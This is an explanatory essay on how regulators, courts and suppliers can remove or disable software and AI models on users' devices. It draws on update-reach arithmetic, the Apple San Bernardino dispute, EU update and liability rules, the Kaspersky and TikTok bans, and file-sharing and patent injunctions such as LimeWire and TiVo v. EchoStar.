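Suppose that a company sells a writing assistant with a small AI model inside, and a regulator orders it to delete the model. There are N copies. A share c of them still connect to the company's update server, and a share a of those connected copies install the update. The number left is:

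Copies left = N × (1 − c × a)

If 90% of a million copies are still connected and 95% of those install the update, it removes 855,000 copies and leaves 145,000. Of the copies left, 45,000 are connected but didn't install the update. The other 100,000 are offline and would remain even if the company persuaded every connected user to accept it.

These figures are invented, but Tesla's counts give a sense of the real scale. Its first quarterly count corresponds to a combined c × a of about 0.90, and its count at the end of 2025 to about 0.99. At the later rate, about 12,000 of a million copies would remain. Reaching that rate took two years, even though the owners didn't lose their product. The rate would probably be lower for a model that people want to keep. Users of file-sharing programs, for instance, had good reason to avoid an upgrade that blocked their downloads.

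The formula also treats N as fixed. If one in fifty of the 855,000 users who lost the model had first saved the weights elsewhere, another 17,100 copies would survive, for a total of 162,100. A Tesla without the update endangers people near that car, whereas each surviving set of weights could be copied again. For gpt-oss-120b running on its own, c is zero, so the update removes nothing.

### Ordering a company to write and sign code

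The French order specified the result Apple had to achieve and left the method to Apple, as recall orders commonly do. A government might want to specify the code itself if a supplier refused to act or insisted that it could not remove a model. In 2016, American courts came close to deciding whether they could order this.

In February 2016, a magistrate judge ordered Apple to help the FBI unlock the work iPhone of one of the two attackers who had killed 14 people in San Bernardino, California, the previous December. The FBI did not have the passcode, and the phone might erase its data after ten wrong guesses. Apple was to write a version of its operating system without that limit, sign it and load it onto this one phone.

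The order relied on the All Writs Act of 1789, which lets federal courts issue orders necessary or appropriate in aid of their jurisdiction. In *United States v. New York Telephone Co.* (1977) the Supreme Court had used the Act to make a telephone company help install a device that recorded dialled numbers. The Court considered how closely the company was connected to the matter, how heavy the burden on the company was and whether the investigators needed its help.

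The government argued that Apple met this test. Apple had made the phone, controlled its software and alone held the signing key. The county that employed the attacker owned the phone and had agreed to the search. Apple estimated that the work would take six to ten employees two to four weeks.

Apple replied that the telephone company only had to provide facilities and help of a kind it already used, whereas Apple would have to create something new that it considered dangerous. Congress had considered giving the government such a power but hadn't done so. Apple also argued that computer code is speech and that forcing engineers to write it would violate the First Amendment. It expected other prosecutors to make the same demand once the software existed. Two weeks after the California order, a magistrate judge in New York refused a similar request in a drugs case. The FBI then got into the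 San Bernardino phone with outside help and the government dropped the matter, so no appeals court ruled on these arguments.

An order to delete an AI model would be easier to defend on some of these points. The supplier would be responsible for the product at issue, whereas Apple had no part in the crime. Chrome can already remove Gemini Nano, so Google would have to write very little new code. But courts can use the All Writs Act only in support of a case already before them, so a regulator with no statute, lawsuit or warrant behind it couldn't use the Act to have software deleted.

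Britain's Investigatory Powers Act 2016 can compel a company to do engineering work, but only for surveillance, so it wouldn't support an order to delete a dangerous model. With a judicial commissioner's approval, a minister can serve a technical capability notice on a telecommunications operator, a term broad enough to include Apple. The notice can require the company to build and maintain the means to help with surveillance warrants, including by removing encryption that it applied itself. The company may not reveal the notice without permission. In early 2025 newspapers reported that Apple had received a notice requiring access to encrypted iCloud backups, and that February Apple stopped offering the strongest form of backup encryption to new British users. Apple's reaction shows that a company can withdraw a feature from a country instead of writing the code a notice requires.

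India tried to use updates to add software. On 28 November 2025, its telecommunications department ordered phone makers to install a government app, Sanchar Saathi, on new phones within 90 days. The app helps people report fraud and block stolen phones. Makers had to try to add it through a software update to phones already made and in shops, and to ensure that nobody disabled or restricted its functions. Opposition politicians and privacy groups called the order surveillance, Reuters reported that Apple would not comply, and the minister said that users could delete the app. The government withdrew the requirement on 3 December.

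Many security specialists object to compelled code because it could make people distrust updates in general. During the Apple dispute, Christopher Soghoian, then at the American Civil Liberties Union, argued that people who feared government software in their updates would turn updates off and miss the fixes that protect them from criminals. Later withdrawals would also reach fewer copies. If a disputed deletion led enough users of the writing assistant to disconnect that c fell from 0.9 to 0.8, the next deletion order would leave 240,000 copies instead of 145,000.

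Supporters of a deletion power can answer that it needn't involve secrecy. A regulator can publish the order, the supplier can publish the code, and everyone can receive the same package. A spying tool aimed at one suspect has none of these safeguards. Samsung announced in advance that it would disable people's phones, and there is little sign that Americans stopped installing updates as a result. But those phones could catch fire, and their owners got their money back. People may be less forgiving if the government removes a model they like because of what a stranger might do with it. The case for a deletion power is therefore strongest when the danger is well documented and the order is public, and weakest when officials can't explain the threat without revealing it.

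### When deletion without consent is unlawful

A supplier that deletes software without permission or a legal order may break the law. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes it an offence to intentionally damage a computer without authorisation by sending it code, and it defines damage to include making data or a program unavailable. Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990 has a similar offence. Suppliers usually rely on the user's agreement to receive updates. That agreement is a fair defence for replacing a faulty version of the supplier's own program, but a weaker one for removing the program entirely. It would hardly cover searching the whole disk for copies and derivatives that the user had saved elsewhere.

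In the EU, the ePrivacy Directive generally requires consent before anyone stores information on a user's device or accesses information already there, unless this is strictly necessary for a service the user has asked for. A deletion the user doesn't want fits that exception poorly. Under the 2019 Digital Content Directive, a trader that supplies software over a period may make changes beyond those needed to keep it in line with the contract only if the contract allows them and gives a valid reason. If such a change harms the consumer's use of the software more than slightly, the consumer can normally end the contract.

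In July 2009, Amazon deleted copies of George Orwell's *1984* and *Animal Farm* from customers' Kindles because the company that had sold them through Amazon's store didn't have the rights. Amazon refunded the price, but a student sued over notes that the deletion had made useless. In the settlement, Amazon paid $150,000 and promised not to delete books remotely from American customers' Kindles except in a few cases, such as when a court or regulator orders the deletion.

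A legal order to delete an AI model would give its supplier a strong defence in the country that issued the order, but it wouldn't automatically authorise the supplier to alter computers abroad. If an American agency told a company to delete a model everywhere, the company could face a fine in the United States for leaving copies on German laptops, or a claim in Germany for removing them. It could limit the deletion to devices in the United States, or ask German users to agree to it.

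## Duties to maintain software and orders to stop updating it

A supplier can remotely remove or disable software only while it can still send updates. New EU rules will require many suppliers to maintain that ability for years after a sale. The US government, by contrast, has forbidden companies to update Kaspersky's antivirus software and the TikTok app, which it considered security risks.

Suppose a company abandons its AI writing assistant after a year. It switches off its update server, the engineers who knew the code leave, and nobody looks after the signing key. If a regulator discovers a danger in the third year, it has no one it can order to send a fix. A five-year duty to support the product would have given the company a reason to keep the server, the key and some of the staff. But lawmakers wrote such duties to close security holes and protect buyers, so they are only partly suited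 to withdrawing a program from users' devices.

### The Cyber Resilience Act

The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) covers hardware and software that can connect to a device or network and that companies supply commercially in the EU, even free of charge. According to *EU Cyber Resilience Act*, the law firm Addleshaw Goddard's summary of the European Commission's final guidance, the Act covers an app installed on a phone but generally not a web application that people use only through a browser. The Act therefore deals mainly with software on users' own devices.

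The European Union (2024) requires manufacturers to set a support period that reflects how long people will probably use the product. The period must be at least five years, unless the expected use is shorter. During it, the manufacturer must deal with vulnerabilities (weaknesses an attacker could exploit). Buyers must be told the month and year in which support ends. Each security update must stay available for at least ten years after its release or until support ends, whichever is later. An annex also requires automatic security updates, where applicable, "enabled as a default setting". Users must have an easy way to turn them off, so they can close the update channel that the supplier has to maintain.

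A manufacturer that has reason to believe its product does not meet the Act's security requirements must immediately correct, withdraw or recall it. National authorities can order the same steps for a product that poses a significant cybersecurity risk. Manufacturers face fines of up to €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

These powers concern the security of the product itself. If a hostile web page could take over an AI assistant and make it steal the user's files, the assistant would have a vulnerability. A model that writes malware when its user asks may not have one, because nobody has broken into the user's device or software. An authority would need another law, such as the AI Act, to recall such a model.

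Since 11 September 2026, the EU Cyber Resilience Act has required a manufacturer that learns of attackers exploiting a vulnerability in its product to send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours and to inform the affected users. Jones Day's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) notes that this requirement covers products already on the market, and according to Addleshaw Goddard it continues after support has ended. The European Commission's *Commission publishes new guidance to support timely Cyber Resilience Act implementation* confirms that the main obligations, including the support period, apply from 11 December 2027. They do not apply to products placed on the market before then unless someone substantially modifies the product later.

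This exemption may be very wide for software. The draft *Commission guidance on the application of Regulation (EU) 2024/2847 (Cyber Resilience Act)* (2026) treats a company as placing "a virtually infinite number of copies" of a program on the market when it first offers the program for download. On this reading, if a company releases a program on 10 December 2027, the Act does not require anyone to support a copy of the same version that a customer downloads in 2029.

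### Updates owed to consumers

The European Union's Digital Content Directive, *Directive (EU) 2019/770* (2019), gives consumers a contractual right to updates if they pay for software or, in most cases, provide personal data in return. The law firm Taylor Wessing explains that the right lasts for the whole supply period when software is supplied continuously, and otherwise for as long as the consumer may reasonably expect. Someone with a three-year subscription to the writing assistant is therefore owed three years of updates, but the period is not fixed for someone who bought it outright.

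Consumers don't have to install updates and can keep using the old version. But if they wait too long to install an update, the supplier isn't liable for faults caused only by the missing update, provided that the supplier warned them of the consequences and gave adequate instructions.

A consumer who wants to end the contract because an update removed important features normally has 30 days to do so, and can recover money paid in advance for the remaining period. The supplier can avoid this by letting the consumer keep the old version at no extra cost, as long as that version still meets the contract. But leaving the old version in place would defeat a withdrawal, because that is the version the regulator wants removed.

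After the contract ends, the directive requires the consumer to stop using the software and allows the supplier to block it. This is one of the few maintenance rules that put a duty on the person who holds the copy. But it would rarely help a regulator, because a user who wants to keep the model has no reason to end the contract over an update.

### Liability and control over updates

Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put the new Product Liability Directive into national law, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*. The directive covers products placed on the market after that date. Under its preamble, software is a product whether it is on a device or in the cloud, and developers of AI systems are manufacturers. A person who suffers injury, property damage or the loss of private data can claim compensation without proving that the manufacturer was careless, but must show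 that a defect caused the harm.

Manufacturers have long had a defence if they can show that the defect arose only after the product went on sale. *EU Product Liability Directive 101* explains that they lose this defence if the defect came from an update, or the lack of one, that was within their control. The directive defines control to include the ability to supply updates, directly or through someone else.

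Suppose a household robot is safe when sold, but two years later attackers find a way to make it drive into people. If the manufacturer could have sent a fix and didn't, an injured owner has a claim. If the manufacturer sent one and the owner refused to install it, the directive's preamble indicates that the manufacturer shouldn't be liable. The directive doesn't oblige anyone to provide updates, but it can make abandoning a product expensive. A manufacturer that can't repair the robot also has a financial reason to disable it remotely.

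The same rule may discourage some companies from keeping any control over their software. A developer choosing between an app it can update and a plain downloadable file might release the file, because it could then argue that later defects were outside its control.

### Weaker duties in Britain and the United States

Since April 2024, makers of consumer smart devices in the UK have had to publish the minimum period for which they will provide security updates. The Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure Act 2022 does not set the length of that period, so a company could lawfully promise a month. The Act applies to phones, cameras and televisions, but not to most laptops or to stand-alone software that people download onto them. A minister can order a recall of devices that do not comply. The Consumer Rights Act 2015 requires digital content that people pay for to be of satisfactory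 quality but, unlike EU law, does not expressly require updates.

The United States has no general federal duty to support consumer software, although since 2023 Congress has required makers of connected medical devices to plan for security patches. Buyers often can't find out how long support will last. *Smart Device Makers' Failure to Provide Updates May Leave You Smarting* (2024), a staff paper from the Federal Trade Commission, the main US consumer-protection agency, covered 184 connected products, from phones to toothbrushes. For 163 of them (88.6%), the manufacturer's product page gave no support period or end date. Staff then searched Google for up to three minutes per product and still found neither for 124. One device's product page listed "lifetime" support, but another page on the manufacturer's site showed that its security updates had stopped in 2021.

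FTC staff suggested that a company might break existing law by not saying how long it will support a product. A written warranty has to describe clearly what it covers, and a company that implies its product will keep working may deceive buyers if it hides when updates will stop. Both arguments depend on the facts of each sale. Neither would require a company that had honestly announced one year of support to provide a second.

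### Applying the duties to open-weight models

Responsibility is easiest to assign when a company builds an open-weight model into its own product. CMS's *AI in every product* explains that a company that sells such a product under its own name counts as the manufacturer under the Cyber Resilience Act, even if the model is open source. If a small firm sells a legal drafting program that runs Qwen 3 on the customer's laptop, the firm must deal with vulnerabilities in Qwen 3 as well as in its own code. It must report a problem in the model to Alibaba, but it can't just wait for Alibaba to act and might have to send customers a different model.

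A lawyer who downloads Qwen 3 directly has no such firm responsible for the copy. Under the Act, open-source software counts as on the market only if its supplier makes money from it, for example by charging for the software or by charging more for support than it costs to provide. OpenAI gives away gpt-oss-120b under an open-source licence, so it has a good argument that it isn't the manufacturer of that model. A regulator might reply that the free model brings customers to OpenAI's paid services, which the Act's preamble treats as a possible sign of commercial activity. In any case, OpenAI released the model in August 2025, more than two years before the main duties begin.

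A model's licence also affects which rules apply. The Act reserves its open-source treatment for software that people may freely use, modify and redistribute, and Google's terms for Gemma 3 forbid certain uses. A future model on similar terms would probably fall under the ordinary rules if Google supplied it as part of its business.

It is also uncertain whether a bare weights file is "software". The Act defines software as computer code, and the Commission's draft guidance describes code as instructions, either for a processor or in a programming language. Weights are numbers that such instructions work on. Someone who published only the weights could therefore argue that they aren't software, but the developer of a complete chat program couldn't use this argument.

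An organisation that gives sustained support to open-source software meant for commercial use, but is not its manufacturer, may count as a "steward". A steward must have a cybersecurity policy and cooperate with authorities that ask for help in reducing a risk. The Act does not require stewards to support the software for five years or to recall it, and they are exempt from its fines.

OpenAI keeps some control over gpt-oss-120b after publishing its weights, because it can still offer people a safer version. A court that applied the liability directive might therefore hold OpenAI responsible for failing to offer a fix, but not for users' failure to install it. OpenAI would first argue that the directive doesn't apply, because it exempts open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity.

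The Cyber Resilience Act requires a manufacturer that is closing down to inform the authorities and, as far as possible, its users beforehand. The manufacturer doesn't have to hand over its code or signing key. Unless a buyer takes over the business, every connected copy then becomes free-standing in practice. Lawmakers could require companies to deposit their keys with a trustee, but a thief who stole such a key could use it to help send malicious updates to all the users at once. If an open-weight developer closed down, it would make less difference because the developer had no update channel.

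### The Kaspersky ban

Many American homes and businesses once used antivirus software from Kaspersky, a Moscow-based cybersecurity company. The *Final Determination* (2024) of the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security banned the company from supplying such software to Americans. The Justice Department had asked for a review in August 2021. Commerce demanded documents in May 2022 and sent Kaspersky a provisional decision in October 2023. It then considered the company's proposed safeguards and signed the ban in June 2024, almost three years after the request.

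Commerce relied on emergency economic powers and on rules about technology from foreign adversaries, so it didn't have to prove that the program was defective. It argued that Russia could compel Kaspersky to cooperate with its security services, and that antivirus software has access to everything on a computer. Kaspersky could use this access to collect sensitive data or install malware, and could withhold updates to expose chosen customers to attack. The company denied that it could deliberately gather Americans' sensitive data, and offered changes to its US operations and technical controls. Commerce found them insufficient, partly because staff in Russia would still have access.

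The ban had two stages. From 20 July 2024, Kaspersky could no longer make new agreements with Americans for the software. From 29 September, it could no longer send existing customers updates to the program or to the list of "signatures" it uses to recognise malware, and it had to stop operating its cloud-based threat network in the United States. Resale also became illegal. The Bureau of Industry and Security told customers that they could keep using the program without legal penalty but would bear the risks.

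Most home users didn't have to decide what to do, because Kaspersky arranged for UltraAV, an antivirus program from the American company Pango, to take over nearly a million US customers. Kaspersky emailed them about the change in early September. From about 19 September, an update on Windows computers removed Kaspersky's program and installed UltraAV. Many customers hadn't understood that this would happen automatically, and some thought the unfamiliar program was malware. Others complained that it came back after they removed it. Kaspersky said it wanted to avoid a gap in protection.

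The government had ordered neither the removal nor the replacement. Kaspersky could do both because it still had a working update channel and acted about ten days before the cut-off. The ban on updates had no stated exception for updates that deleted the program, so Kaspersky might have broken the law by sending the same update in October. A government that wants copies removed should therefore order the removal before a ban on updates takes effect, or exempt it from the ban.

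The order also depended on Kaspersky's obedience. It made sending updates illegal, but didn't disconnect the remaining copies. If Russia had been ready to make the company attack American computers, the threat of a US penalty might not have stopped a malicious update, but uninstalling the program would have.

### The TikTok law

Congress passed a similar ban in April 2024 on TikTok, the video app then owned by the Chinese company ByteDance. Unless ByteDance sold the American business, the law would, from 19 January 2025, bar app stores from distributing, maintaining or updating the app in the United States and bar hosting companies from supporting it. A company that broke the law could owe $5,000 for each user who got access to the app or an update as a result. The law set no penalty for people who kept the app on their phones.

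The Justice Department told a court in December 2024 that the law would not directly bar existing users from the app, but that the loss of support would eventually make the app unworkable. The law could do this faster than the Kaspersky order because TikTok's videos come from servers, and without hosting an installed copy can display almost nothing.

The Supreme Court upheld the law on 17 January 2025. TikTok shut down its American service the next evening and restored it within a day, after President-elect Donald Trump promised to delay enforcement. Apple and Google kept the app out of their stores until 13 February. Until then, people who already had it could use it but couldn't get updates from the stores, and some sellers advertised phones with TikTok installed for thousands of dollars. Trump repeatedly extended the delay until a new joint venture, with ByteDance as a minority owner,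 took over the US business in January 2026. The app was missing from the stores for less than four weeks, which was too short to show how well it would have worked after years without updates.

### Copies that nobody updates

An update ban is less intrusive than remote deletion because officials don't enter anyone's computer, and users have time to save their data and find a replacement. It also removes a distrusted supplier's lawful opportunity to add something harmful later.

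An order to stop updates may leave the people who keep the program worse off. Without new signatures, Kaspersky's software would miss new malware while still appearing to protect the computer, which is close to the harm that the US Commerce Department feared from Russia. Criminals can also use an infected computer to attack others, so the owner doesn't bear all of the risk. Microsoft ended general support for Windows XP in April 2014, but so many machines still ran it three years later that the company released a free emergency patch during the WannaCry ransomware attack. A ban on updates would have made that patch illegal without a special exemption.

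A supplier could make copies fail more reliably without updates by designing its program to stop unless it receives a new permission every month. A ban on sending these permissions would then disable the connected copies, much like a recall, except where users had moved the weights to another program.

Weights do not wear out, so a copy of Qwen 3 run with the same program and settings will do the same arithmetic in 2036 as it does today. The program that runs it may stop working on newer computers, but volunteers can write another, and a user can keep an old machine offline. The model's knowledge goes out of date, although a user can paste newer facts, such as next year's tax rates, into the question. A model that is good at finding security flaws will find fewer in well-defended systems as those flaws are fixed, but it can still examine new code that nobody has checked.

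Old weights can become more useful as holders train them further and cheaper hardware lets more people run large models at home. If the US government banned DeepSeek from updating R1, Americans might lose access to a safer version, but their existing copies would work as well as before.

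## Court injunctions that reach copies on users' machines

A government imposed the bans on Kaspersky and TikTok, but a private company can also try to have software on other people's devices disabled by suing the supplier for an injunction. In 2006 TiVo, a maker of digital video recorders, persuaded a Texas judge to order a competitor to disable recording on millions of boxes in customers' homes, although the customers were not parties to the case.

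### What a claimant has to prove

A claimant who wins a lawsuit in the United States doesn't automatically get an injunction. In *eBay v. MercExchange* (2006), a patent case, the Supreme Court held that the claimant must show four things:

- it has suffered an injury that nobody can put right later;
- money would not be adequate compensation;
- an order is justified, given the hardship to each side;
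- an order would not harm the public interest.

Stephen Wilson, a federal judge in California, applied this test to StreamCast, the company behind the file-sharing program Morpheus, in *Metro-Goldwyn-Mayer Studios, Inc. v. Grokster, Ltd* (2007). He gave two reasons why money would not be enough. StreamCast had encouraged so much copyright infringement that it would almost certainly be unable to pay the damages. People who downloaded a song through Morpheus could also pass perfect copies to others outside it, and the record companies couldn't recover damages from StreamCast for those copies.

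A claimant could make much the same argument about copies of an AI model's weights. The argument about StreamCast's finances is more awkward for anyone seeking a withdrawal, because a company's lack of money helps justify an injunction but also makes the company less likely to have the staff and servers to carry it out.

The last two parts of the test can protect users. A month after the eBay decision, another Texas judge refused to order Microsoft to redesign Windows and Office and turn off the servers that activated copies of Office. The patent covered only the activation feature, a small part of each product, and the judge worried about disruption to the public.

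Permanent injunctions also take a long time. TiVo sued in January 2004, got its injunction in August 2006 and was still arguing about it in 2011. A claimant facing an urgent danger would need a preliminary injunction, which a court can grant before trial if the claimant will probably win and can't safely wait.

### Who has to obey

Under Rule 65(d) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, an injunction must describe in reasonable detail what it requires or forbids. The record companies asked Judge Wilson to forbid StreamCast from a list of acts, including "enabling" or "permitting" infringement. He refused, partly because some of the words covered more than what StreamCast had done wrong and partly because the list was unclear.

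An order to delete an AI model could identify the file by its hash, a number computed from the file's contents. But the hash changes if anyone alters the file. Wilson gave the example of a recording of "What a Wonderful World", which would no longer match its hash on a blocking list if someone shortened it by one second. Compressing a model also changes its hash. A court would therefore have to choose between a precise description that doesn't cover altered versions and a broader one that people can't apply with confidence.

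An injunction binds the parties to the lawsuit and their officers, agents, employees and lawyers. It also binds anyone who knows about the order and acts together with them. A programmer who secretly helped StreamCast evade an injunction could be held in contempt, but someone who only used Morpheus, its file-sharing program, at home could not. Learned Hand, a federal appeals judge, wrote in 1930 that a court "cannot lawfully enjoin the world at large", because people are entitled to a hearing first. Copyright owners can sue individual users who infringe if they can find them.

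American courts can avoid this problem by ordering the supplier to change the users' copies. The users then don't have to do anything, but they may lose part of a product without being heard.

English courts can also make orders against "persons unknown". In 2003, shortly before *Harry Potter and the Order of the Phoenix* was published, someone offered stolen copies to newspapers. The High Court granted the publisher an injunction against the unnamed people who had them. In 2023, in a case about Traveller encampments, the UK Supreme Court confirmed that an injunction can bind people who had done nothing when the court made it. The claimant must show a compelling need and take real steps to publicise the order, and the court must set tight limits on its duration and area.

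This kind of order would suit stolen weights better than published ones. If someone leaked a company's secret model, the company could seek an injunction against everyone who held the file without permission, but people who downloaded Qwen 3 under its open-source licence have permission. To have a holder of the leaked file punished, the company would still have to identify that person and show that they knew about the order.

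When a party disobeys an injunction, an American judge can order it to make payments for civil contempt, either to force it to comply or to compensate the other side. A party that can't comply has a defence, but good intentions don't excuse a party that could have complied.

### Kazaa and Morpheus

On 5 September 2005 Murray Wilcox, a judge in Sydney, ruled against the companies behind Kazaa, a program that let people copy music from one another's computers. At the start of 2004, the Kazaa website had claimed that over 317 million people had downloaded the program. In a summary of the judgment, Wilcox (2005) was anxious not to make an order that the companies could obey only by also stopping lawful sharing.

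In *Universal Music Australia Pty Ltd v Sharman License Holdings Ltd* (2005), the Federal Court of Australia forbade the companies to authorise infringement in Australia, but let them continue if they changed Kazaa in one of two ways. They could build a compulsory keyword filter into all new copies and put "maximum pressure" on existing users to upgrade, through dialogue boxes on the Kazaa website. Or they could make one part of Kazaa's search system answer requests for listed songs with only licensed works and warnings. Neither option required them to disable old copies. The main company, Sharman Networks, had no technical means of forcing users to upgrade, according to evidence that Wilson later quoted in the Morpheus case.

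Wilcox gave the companies two months. That December, Sharman stopped people with Australian internet addresses from downloading Kazaa, but this did not affect the copies they already had. The record companies started contempt proceedings. In July 2006 they settled their worldwide dispute with Sharman, which agreed to pay more than $100 million and to filter the system.

The Morpheus case better shows how well persuasion works. StreamCast began distributing a version with a filter in November 2006, after Wilson had found it liable but before any injunction. From 15 December it sent messages to users of older versions that "strongly recommended" an upgrade. According to Wilson, StreamCast admitted that only about a third of download sessions in December and January used software with the filter. This figure counts sessions, so a larger share of users may have upgraded if the heaviest downloaders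 kept the old version.

StreamCast said the filter blocked 92.5% of copyrighted audio and video files. If that was true, and people with and without the filter tried to download similar files, it would have stopped about 31% of all attempts (a third of 92.5%). The record companies thought the filter was much less effective. Their investigator found that users could still download every song in the Billboard Top 40 in December.

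The record companies wanted StreamCast to send pop-up messages annoying enough to make people abandon the old versions. They also wanted it to delete forum posts that helped users find unfiltered copies, and to stop earning advertising income from those copies. In October 2007 Judge Wilson ordered StreamCast to reduce infringement as effectively as possible while preserving lawful uses. StreamCast would have to provide a filter and encourage upgrades, and Wilson planned to appoint an expert, called a special master, to help settle the technical details. He refused the advertising ban as premature but kept it available as a penalty for contempt.

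Judge Wilson also refused to shut StreamCast down, and doubted that a shutdown would be the best way to stop infringement. He had found in 2003 that if the company turned off all its computers, users could continue sharing "with little or no interruption". If StreamCast stayed in business, it could at least keep offering them the upgrade. The company filed for bankruptcy in April 2008, so this approach was barely tested.

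Another file-sharing company, iMesh, reported more success. It couldn't force upgrades either, but it told Wilson in evidence that "at most hundreds or thousands" of customers still used its old software. This was the company's impression, not a count. If it was roughly right, patient encouragement can eventually get most people to upgrade, at least when the new version still does something they want.

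### TiVo v. EchoStar

TiVo owned a patent on a way to record television and play it back at the same time. It sued EchoStar, whose Dish satellite service supplied boxes that did this, and a jury awarded TiVo about $74 million. In its *Final Judgment and Permanent Injunction* (2006), the US District Court for the Eastern District of Texas ordered EchoStar to stop selling eight models and, within 30 days, to disable recording to and playback from the hard disk in all but 192,708 of the boxes customers already had. The order did not distinguish between bought and rented boxes.

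TiVo (2008) explained the unusual number of exempt boxes in a letter to the judge. These were the boxes for which the jury had awarded lost profits, so TiVo had in effect already been compensated for them. Henson (2006) reported in *Federal Circuit Stays Injunction In Echostar Case* that the order would have turned off about four million others. The judge, David Folsom, accepted this burden on the public because the recorders were for entertainment and public health didn't depend on them.

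EchoStar did not have to disable the boxes within 30 days, because the Federal Circuit, the appeals court for patent cases, suspended the injunction in October 2006, and it took effect only in April 2008. By then EchoStar had sent the boxes new software, which it believed no longer infringed the patent, so customers could still record. *TiVo, Inc. v. EchoStar Corporation* (Lourie, 2010), an appeal ruling that the full court later replaced, records EchoStar's statement that 15 engineers had spent 8,000 hours on the redesign. TiVo argued that the changes were trivial and that EchoStar had in any case failed to disable the recorders. Folsom agreed in 2009 and imposed sanctions of nearly $90 million. The judge also required EchoStar to get approval before trying another redesign (Harness IP, 2011).

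In April 2011 the full Federal Circuit upheld the finding of contempt for failing to disable the recorders, but sent the question of whether the new software still infringed back to Folsom. EchoStar's good faith was no defence, according to Justia's *TiVo, Inc. v. EchoStar Corp* (2011), and it had waived its arguments that the order was vague and too broad (Finnegan, 2011). Five judges nevertheless thought the instruction too unclear to enforce through contempt, according to *Patent Contempt* by WilmerHale, a law firm that represented TiVo. The 2006 order might have prevented years of argument if it had stated whether new software was an acceptable alternative to disabling the recorders.

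At that point, analysts estimated that between 500,000 and 4 million boxes were affected, according to Next TV's *Dish Running Out of DVR Space*. Less than two weeks after the ruling, Dish and EchoStar agreed to pay TiVo $500 million in a settlement that ended the injunction. The threat to the boxes had helped TiVo get paid, but EchoStar never had to carry out the injunction.

A private claimant can make such a bargain because the injunction protects the claimant's own interests. If the complaint were that a model helped people make weapons, a payment to the claimant would leave everyone else at risk. A public authority that sued for an injunction, as American state attorneys general can under consumer-protection laws, would have more reason to insist on removal.

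### i4i v. Microsoft

In August 2009 another judge of the same Texas court ordered Microsoft to remove a feature from Word. i4i, a small Toronto software company, had a patent on a method of handling custom XML, which companies use to label parts of a document so other programs can find them. Microsoft eventually owed i4i about $290 million.

The injunction prohibited Microsoft from selling copies of Word that could open files containing custom XML. It did not apply to copies bought before it took effect, so their owners could keep using the feature and Microsoft could keep helping them with it. The Federal Circuit approved this limit in December 2009 because it spared the public most of the disruption. The court also gave Microsoft five months to comply instead of 60 days, because Microsoft had presented evidence that it needed at least that long. From January 2010, Microsoft sold Word in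 the United States without the feature.

Microsoft had plenty of money and an update service that already reached many of the old copies, so it could have tried to remove the feature from those too if the court had ordered it. The order therefore shows that a judge may leave existing copies alone even when the supplier has a way to reach them. Companies had built their document systems around Word, and many would have lost more from a sudden change than a household that could no longer record a film.

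### LimeWire and the Pirate Edition

People had downloaded the file-sharing program LimeWire an estimated 200 million times, according to the Los Angeles Times' *LimeWire goes down, but where do its users go?* (2010). Its users had little lawful sharing to lose. In *Arista Records LLC v. Lime Group LLC*, the May 2010 ruling that found the company liable, Judge Wood accepted an expert's estimate that 98.8% of the files users requested were probably unauthorised copies.

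On 26 October 2010, Judge Kimba Wood issued a permanent injunction with the company's consent. Loeb & Loeb's *Arista Records LLC v. Lime Wire LLC* (2010) summarises its terms. The company had to disable file trading for users of both current and older versions and give everyone a tool for uninstalling the program. It needed the record companies' permission before offering a new version. Any buyer of its assets had to agree to be bound by the order, so the company could not escape it by selling the software. The company also had 14 days to report on its progress, according to InformationWeek's *LimeWire Ordered To Shut Down*.

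The company had built a remote switch into version 5.5.11 and later versions, and used it to disable those copies. Version 5.5.10 and earlier versions had no switch, so they kept working unless their owners chose to uninstall or upgrade them. The company also couldn't turn off the network they used, because it ran between users' own computers.

Surveys by the market research company NPD suggest that the order reduced LimeWire's use. Among Americans who used file-sharing services to get music, the share using LimeWire fell from 56% in the third quarter of 2010 to 32% in the fourth, even though the injunction came almost four weeks into that quarter. But some LimeWire users moved to similar programs. The share using FrostWire, which other programmers had built from LimeWire's published code, rose from 10% to 21% over the same period.

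Within a few weeks of the injunction, an anonymous group released "LimeWire: Pirate Edition". The group said that it had removed the program's dependence on the company's servers and disabled its remote settings, so the company could not shut it down remotely. It had also removed the advertising toolbar and made the paid features free. MTLR's *LimeWire Pirates*, a law review article, recounts that LimeWire got a court order closing the website of "MetaPirate", the hacker who first offered this version. By then people were sharing it through torrents, which let users download a file from one another without a central website. Volunteers later continued the program under the name WireShare.

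The clause about buyers didn't apply to the programmers, because they hadn't bought anything. LimeWire had published its source code under an open licence, so anyone with the skill could modify it. The injunction covered the programmers only if they were secretly working with LimeWire. Otherwise, the record companies needed a new case against people they couldn't name.

### Why some orders reached further

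In practice, an injunction's effect on installed copies depended most on whether the company could send commands to them. EchoStar could change every connected box by satellite, while Sharman could only ask Kazaa's users to upgrade. The company behind LimeWire could disable version 5.5.11 but not version 5.5.10.

The supplier also needs enough money to maintain that channel and enough assets for financial penalties to deter it from disobeying. StreamCast was bankrupt six months after Wilson's ruling. A rich defendant is easier to pressure but won't necessarily obey sooner. EchoStar had the money to comply, but it could also afford a year of redesign work, several appeals and finally a settlement.

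Closed code makes an injunction more effective because users can't easily repair what the supplier has disabled. Few Dish customers could have written new software for a satellite box, and the box was of little use without Dish's signal. LimeWire's code was published, which let outsiders restore what the company had disabled almost immediately.

A judge must also be willing to burden people who have done nothing wrong. Folsom was willing to do this when users stood to lose recorded television. The Word injunction spared existing customers, and both Wilcox and Wilson tried to preserve lawful file-sharing. A harsh order was easier to justify against LimeWire because its service relied almost entirely on unauthorised files, and the company also agreed to the order.

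### Suing the developer of a connected model

Suppose a competitor proves that the model inside a company's writing assistant infringes the competitor's patent. The app still connects to the company's server, so the competitor could ask for an order like the one TiVo won. A well-drafted order would name the app versions and model files, set a deadline for deleting them, and state whether the company may install a different model instead. It could also require the company to report how many devices had deleted them, as LimeWire had to report on its progress.

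The company would point to the Word case and argue that existing customers should keep their copies. This argument would be good if law firms and hospitals had built the assistant into their daily work. The judge might then limit the order to new copies, or give customers a few months to switch. If the company could replace the infringing model with one that worked nearly as well, deletion would be easier to defend because it would cause users little hardship.

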